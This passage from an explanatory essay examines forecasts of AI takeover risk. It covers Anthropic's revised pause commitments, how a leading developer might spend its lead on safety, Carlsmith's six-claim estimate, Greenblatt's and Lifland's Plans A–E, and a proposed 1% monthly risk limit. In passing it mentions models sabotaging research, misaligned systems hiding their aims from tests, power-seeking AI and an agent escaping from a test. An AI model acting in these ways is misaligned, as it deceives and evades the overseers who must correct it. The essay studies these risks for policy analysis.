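| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety | To delay until it is at least as safe as they are |
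| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table doesn't cover a close race against a competitor that is careless or whose safety Anthropic can't judge. Leading companies are only a few months apart, so this may well be the most common situation, and Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in it. The clause on leads also doesn't specify how many months make a lead "significant". In April the company clarified that it might pause in other circumstances too, and by July its *Responsible Scaling Policy* stated that the company would "strongly consider" doing so.

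The promises also apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For AI research, Anthropic's working test is whether a model could fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. METR's finding sounds close to this, but since July Anthropic has made clear that the overall pace has to increase, and that a model doesn't pass just because progress would have been much slower without it.

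Anthropic's main reason for the change is that one company can't control the total risk. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research. In a post announcing the policy, Anthropic (2026) adds that its old thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end. Governments had acted slowly, and the company doubted that it could meet the strictest security standards alone.

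Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a convincing warning because it required a sacrifice, and it might have pushed governments to act. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies. But they viewed the change more favourably after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and a footnote in the old policy let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was moving ahead without equivalent ones. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep, and they welcome its new commitment to publish regular risk reports.

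Others are less forgiving. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that AI companies had created the race themselves by stalling regulation for years. In an online discussion of the new policy, one critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the old policy as binding. If the new promises also become inconvenient, the company could rewrite them too.

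Anthropic's reasoning also leaves out an effect that ChinaTalk describes. If followers make much of their progress by copying, a leader that stops releasing models also slows down the careless developers behind it. This matters less among the top American companies, which depend less on copying.

In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down more than the clause on leads clearly required. It is delaying pretraining for at least six weeks, until January, and has moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks substantial in an industry where rivals are often only a few months apart.

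Six weeks without pretraining is not six weeks without progress, however. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He admits that his model probably understates the effect slightly. He expects more from waiting periods, since they slow the feedback loop itself:

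| Wait before a new model may help with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they assume that the waiting period applies throughout the period of rapid progress.

### Spending a three-month lead

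Suppose a careful developer is three months ahead and wants to spend one month on safety. What remains of its lead depends on what it stops doing. If its new model would double the pace of its research, the choices look like this:

| What the developer does for a month | Lead in capability | Lead in the market |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the new model before release, but uses it for research | 3 months | 2 months |
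| Tests it, and does research with the old model | 2.5 months | 2 months |
| Tests it, and stops all capability research | 2 months | 2 months |

In the middle case, the developer spends a month on work that would have taken half a month with the new model. Testing before release slows the developer least, but it does not protect against a model that causes harm inside the company, for example by sabotaging the research it helps with.

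The developer can also use each month of its lead only once. If it stops all capability research for a month with every new model, and its rival never stops, the two will be level after three models. If it considers a lead of less than a month insignificant, a promise like Anthropic's would stop requiring delays after two models.

A careful developer that appears to be three months ahead may have a smaller lead, because developers can see each other's released models but not the ones used only internally. If it has released its best model and its rival has kept back two months of progress, the real lead is one month, and the planned month of safety work would use up all of it. A developer that suspects this may decide not to risk the delay. If outside evaluators could confirm how far along each company was, a leading developer could more easily use its lead for safety work.

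A careless follower limits how much the month can achieve. Suppose the leader's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a month of safety work halves this, and the follower's system has a 20% chance. If the first system to arrive settles the matter, for instance because its owner can stop anyone else from building one, the month cuts the risk from 10% to 5%. If both systems end up in use and either could cause a catastrophe independently, it achieves much less:

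| What the leader does | Leader's system | Follower's system | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra safety work | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| One month of safety work | 5% | 20% | 24% |
| One month, and the follower adopts what the leader learned | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |

In the second case, most of the remaining risk comes from the follower, which arrives after three months whatever the leader does. The leader gains more by making its safety methods easy to adopt than by perfecting its own system. However, a follower benefits immediately from copying a model's abilities, while copying its safeguards may only slow the follower down.

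The leader can also use the remaining two months to prepare for the follower's system. The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders this kind of head start. Open models are six to seven months behind in hacking, so defenders have about half a year to find and fix the flaws that such a model could exploit. A head start works for software flaws because people can fix them one at a time once they know about them. It is much less useful against a misaligned system, because nobody yet has a reliable fix to distribute.

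Solving that problem may take far longer than any lead now available. Amodei hopes for a lead of a year or two. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries will probably have to slow down together.

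## How much does engineering practice change forecasts of catastrophe?

Careful engineering lowers the overall risk of catastrophe only if careful developers have a good chance of building the first dangerous system. Forecasters can combine the two considerations in a sum over the kinds of project, *k*, that might arrive first:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(k arrives first) × P(catastrophe | k arrives first)

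### An invented example

The figures in this example are fictional and only show how the sum works. The careful and rushed projects both use the mainstream method, while the improvised project may use any method.

| Kind of project | Chance of arriving first | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful mainstream | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Rushed mainstream | 35% | 30% | 10.5% |
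| Improvised | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Total | 100% | | 19.5% |

Rushed projects account for more than half of the total, although a careful project is more likely to arrive first. Improvised projects are the most dangerous kind but contribute the least. Changing one thing at a time shows what matters most:

| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| Halve the risk from careful projects | 16.5% |
| Halve the risk from rushed projects | 14.25% |
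| Halve the risk from improvised projects | 18% |
| Assume that an improvised project would certainly cause a catastrophe | 21.5% |
| Replace all improvised projects with careful ones | 17% |
| Replace all rushed projects with careful ones | 12.5% |

With these figures, persuading rushed frontier developers to take more care would reduce the risk of catastrophe nearly three times as much as eliminating improvised projects. This comparison assumes that improvised projects have only a 5% chance of arriving first. If their chance were 20%, and that of careful projects were 15 percentage points lower, the total risk would rise to 27%.

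The total is most sensitive to the risk from careful projects, because they are the most likely to arrive first. Experts also dispute this risk the most, since it depends on how dangerous neural networks remain after developers have done everything they know how to do. If a forecaster thought this risk could be anywhere from 1% to 40%, the total could range from 14.1% to 37.5%.

A safer method would need its own row, and it would barely change the total risk unless it had a real chance of arriving first. If a method carried a 1% risk of catastrophe and had a 1% chance of arriving first, taken from the careful projects' share, the total would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

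### What the sum leaves out

Changing one input at a time is unrealistic, because extra care can delay a project. Suppose careful developers cut their risk from 10% to 7%, but the delay makes rushed rivals more likely to arrive first. If the careful developers' chance of arriving first falls by about eight percentage points, the benefit is gone. If it falls by 15 points, the total risk rises to 21.2%.

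The 19.5% figure also leaves out the risk from every system after the first. That is right only if whoever builds the first system can prevent later catastrophes, or if later developers learn enough from it to avoid them. If two careful projects and one rushed project all ran their systems, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 43% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7). If their systems shared flaws, it could be as low as 30%, the risk from the rushed project alone.

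The chances of arriving first add up to 100% only if somebody builds such a system. To estimate the risk by a particular date, a forecaster has to multiply the total risk by the chance that somebody builds one by then.

### Building an estimate in steps

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, included that chance in one of the best-known estimates. He divided the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six claims:

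1. People will be able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.
2. They will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Building systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power on a large scale, for instance causing more than $1 trillion of damage.
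5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith judged how likely each claim was if all the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the six probabilities. He got about 5% in April 2021 and had raised this to more than 10% by May 2022. Small changes in the probabilities change the product a lot. If each claim had a probability of 60%, the result would be 4.7% (0.6⁶), and at 70% each it would be 11.8%.

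Engineering practice could affect several of the claims. The third depends heavily on the method, the fourth on testing and release decisions, and the fifth on whether people notice a problem and correct it. If better testing halved the probability of the fourth claim and changed nothing else, it would halve the final figure. But tests catch obvious failures most easily, so the failures that remain may be harder to notice and more likely to grow. If so, the final risk would fall by less than half.

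Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable" and hoped that readers would debate the steps more than the number. The claims in each step are imprecise, and the probabilities are his own judgements. Multiplying many probabilities can also make the result too low if the forecaster is too reluctant to assign high ones or overlooks other routes to the same disaster.

### Estimates for different levels of effort

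Carlsmith's estimate gives a single figure, whatever developers do. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, an AI safety researcher, instead asks how the risk changes with the effort people make:

| Level | Who makes the effort | Time available for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Many governments, cooperating closely | 10 years |
| Plan B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1–3 years |
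| Plan C | The leading company, which spends its lead on safety | 2–9 months |
| Plan D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Very little |
| Plan E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

In July 2026 he and five co-authors used similar levels in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which countries agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, compared the plans in a supplement. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports Lifland's estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, which the table below converts into risks. "Takeoff" here means the time from AI that fully automates coding to AI that could take over.

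| Plan | Takeoff | Risk of takeover | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B: the United States sabotages China's projects to gain time | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: the United States regulates its own companies | About 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company slows down by at least a month | About 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
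| D: companies race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | About 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

The last column gives the range of estimates from five of the authors, all of whom considered Plan D the most likely. We can do the same kind of sum here, with levels of effort in place of kinds of project. If we take the middle of each range and assume that futures outside the table are about as dangerous on average as those in it, the total risk is about 61%, and Plan D accounts for roughly half of that. None of the authors made this calculation, and it combines Lifland's estimates of risk with other people's estimates of how likely each plan is.

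Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, has informal evidence about how much effort to expect. He asked an audience of about 100 people, roughly 40% of them from frontier AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its own AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), the typical answers were three months and a third of the lead, or one month, which would only just qualify as Plan C. A show of hands at a talk by a prominent critic of the industry is weak evidence, but many of those voting had inside knowledge of the companies.

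### A limit of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests a legal limit on the estimated risk that a company's work will cause a catastrophe. Independent assessors with the same access as the company's employees would each estimate this risk over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. A company above the limit would have to reduce its risk, for example by slowing down, using a safer but less efficient design or withdrawing a misaligned model.

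As an illustration, the proposal assumes that three companies racing at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at almost every mental task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Required risk assessments might lower that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The proposal equates this 40% to an average risk of roughly 1% per company per month.

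If *r* is each company's monthly risk, *n* the number of companies and *m* the number of months, the total risk is

1 − (1 − r)^(n × m)

With three companies, 18 months and a monthly risk of 1%, this gives 42%, which agrees with the proposal. But 18 months is the length of a takeoff at full speed, and a limit on risk would probably slow the companies down. If takeoff lasted 30 months, the result would be different:

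| Length of takeoff | Total risk at 1% a month | Monthly risk that gives a total of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 42% | 0.94% |
| 30 months | 60% | 0.57% |

A takeover risk of 75% over 18 months is equivalent to about 2.5% per company per month. A 1% limit would therefore still help over 30 months, but much less than the proposal suggests. Slowing down reduces the total risk only if the monthly risk falls faster than the number of months rises. The formula also treats the companies' risks as independent.

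As the AI Futures Project acknowledges, even 1% is extremely high by engineering standards. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. A risk of 1% a month works out to about 14,000 times that hourly rate, and the outcome would be far worse.

This kind of risk limit rewards careful engineering directly, because a careful company could move faster than a careless one. The project's other proposals would apply the same speed restrictions to both, for example by making companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers, or by banning AI models less than nine months old from AI research. But under a risk limit, a company could also move faster by persuading the assessors that it was careful. The project worries that companies would put pressure on the assessors, or that a government would use the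 assessments to punish a company it disliked.

### How much of the difference comes from engineering?

The plans differ in much more than how carefully engineers work. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, distinguishes similar plans by how committed the government is, how large a lead the developers have, and how worried the leading company is about alignment. In Marsh's Plan D, the leading company isn't worried about alignment and only a handful of employees work on it. Plan B requires a committed US government and a lead of at least a year, and Plan A requires an agreement between rival countries. Greenblatt's 7% therefore depends on diplomacy and much more time as well as good engineering.

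The plans also differ in resources. According to Hamamoto, the supplement to *AI 2040* assumes one million researcher-years of safety work under Plan A and 200 under Plan D. Plan A also has 200,000 times as much computing power for safety. Lifland's risk estimate falls from 75% to 28% with all these changes together, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of careful engineering alone.

Plans C and D offer a better comparison, because both leave decisions to companies and their takeoffs differ by only about a month. Lifland's estimated risk is 75% under Plan D and 60% under Plan C, a reduction of a fifth. Greenblatt is more optimistic about what a company can achieve. Hamamoto reports Greenblatt's 2026 estimates as 45% under Plan D and about 20% under Plan C, a reduction of more than half. If Greenblatt still puts the risk at 75% when almost nobody makes an effort, he must think a small safety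 team with limited resources can prevent many of the takeovers that would otherwise happen. This may explain why, in his 2025 post, he recommended that people concentrate on improving Plans C and D and stressed the importance of company staff and leaders.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate engineering completely, because care and time are hard to separate. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo gives several reasons why alignment work takes more than a few months. Misaligned systems may hide their aims from tests, and developers may have to stop and redo training several times as their methods change. Safety features also add expense, as seat belts and airbags do to a car, and may take extra time. Kokotajlo thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at the greatest possible speed. If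 he is right, a company that wants to be much more careful needs either a lead or rivals who slow down too.

Avoiding a takeover does not guarantee a good outcome. Lifland gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover but only a 42% chance of leading to a great future. Plan A also raises the concern that a few people could use well-aligned AI to seize power. More reliable engineering could make that easier.

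### Judgements, not measurements

There are no data on how often AI takeoffs end in catastrophe. Carlsmith, Greenblatt and Lifland report personal judgements, and the 1% limit comes from an illustration that the AI Futures Project gives "for the sake of example". Gan's model of racing developers starts from the same 75% risk at full speed, so its results don't independently support the project's figures.

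The six authors of *AI 2040* worked on one scenario and could discuss the same evidence, but they still disagreed sharply about Plan C. Hamamoto reports these estimates of the risk of takeover:

| Author | Risk of takeover under Plan C |
|---|---|
| Larsen and Kokotajlo | About 70% |
| Lifland and Dean | About 50% |
| Halstead | About 33% |
| Greenblatt | About 20% |

The gap between the highest and lowest figures is larger than the gap between any two plans in Lifland's table. Lifland's own figure is about 50% in the main scenario but 60% in his supplement, possibly because the supplement treats a slowdown under domestic regulation as a separate plan. The individual authors' estimates of takeover risk under Plan A also vary, from 19% to 30%. If Greenblatt is among them, his estimate has more than doubled from 7% in less than a year, although the newer plan has a shorter takeoff.

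Estimates from different people are even harder to compare. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a collection of such figures, warns that forecasters differ in what they count as doom, the period they cover and the conditions they assume. Qubit reports that the AI Futures Project's team puts the chance of misaligned AI causing human extinction at 10–30%. That is compatible with a 75% risk of takeover if companies race at full speed, since they might go slower and people might survive a takeover. Presenting either number as "the risk from AI" would mislead readers.

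The same person can give very different estimates of the risk. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential threat was more than 50%.

Assessors could correct these estimates only slowly from experience. A company with a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe has an 83% chance of getting through 18 months without one, and a company with a 2.5% monthly risk has a 63% chance. A safe year and a half would therefore barely help assessors tell which estimate was right. They can learn more from smaller failures, such as an agent escaping from a test, but they still have to judge how often a small failure would become a large one.

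One forecaster's risk estimates for different plans are more useful than any single estimate, because they usually rest on the same assumptions. Comparing them shows how much the forecaster thinks extra effort would help. But the differences aren't evidence that the forecaster is right, since someone who assumes that time makes alignment easier will give a lower risk to a plan with more time.

### When forecasters expect care to make little difference

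Some people expect low risk because they think developers will be careful. Pinker and LeCun, for example, argue that engineers will test powerful systems before relying on them. They think a careful project is almost certain to build such a system first and that its risk is low, but they could accept that a careless project would be dangerous. Others find a loss of control implausible however developers work, so they would assign a low risk to any project, careful or careless.

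An older essay, *Success without dignity*, is less confident. It argues that humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the fields working on the problem hardly grow. A nontrivial chance of success is still compatible with a high risk of failure.

At the other extreme, Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods or understanding. They doubt that developers can give such a system the right goals, so using the same methods more carefully would not reassure them. They think governments could prevent a catastrophe with sufficiently aggressive policies.

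The table below uses the invented example to show what these views imply. It keeps the same chances of arriving first (60%, 35% and 5%) and changes only the risks, which are also invented.

| View | Risk if careful, rushed or improvised | Total risk | Total if every project were careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care matters a lot | 10%, 30%, 60% | 19.5% | 10% |
| Low risk however people work | 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
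| High risk however people work | 95%, 98%, 99% | 96.3% | 95% |

Universal care lowers the risk by 9.5 percentage points on the first view, about 0.1 points on the low-risk view and 1.3 points on the high-risk view. Care still roughly halves the risk on the low-risk view, where it is small to begin with, but leaves nearly all of it in place on the high-risk view.

A forecaster who considers the three views equally likely would estimate the total risk at about 39%. Universal care would reduce this to 35%, and nearly nine tenths of the reduction would come from the possibility that care matters a lot.
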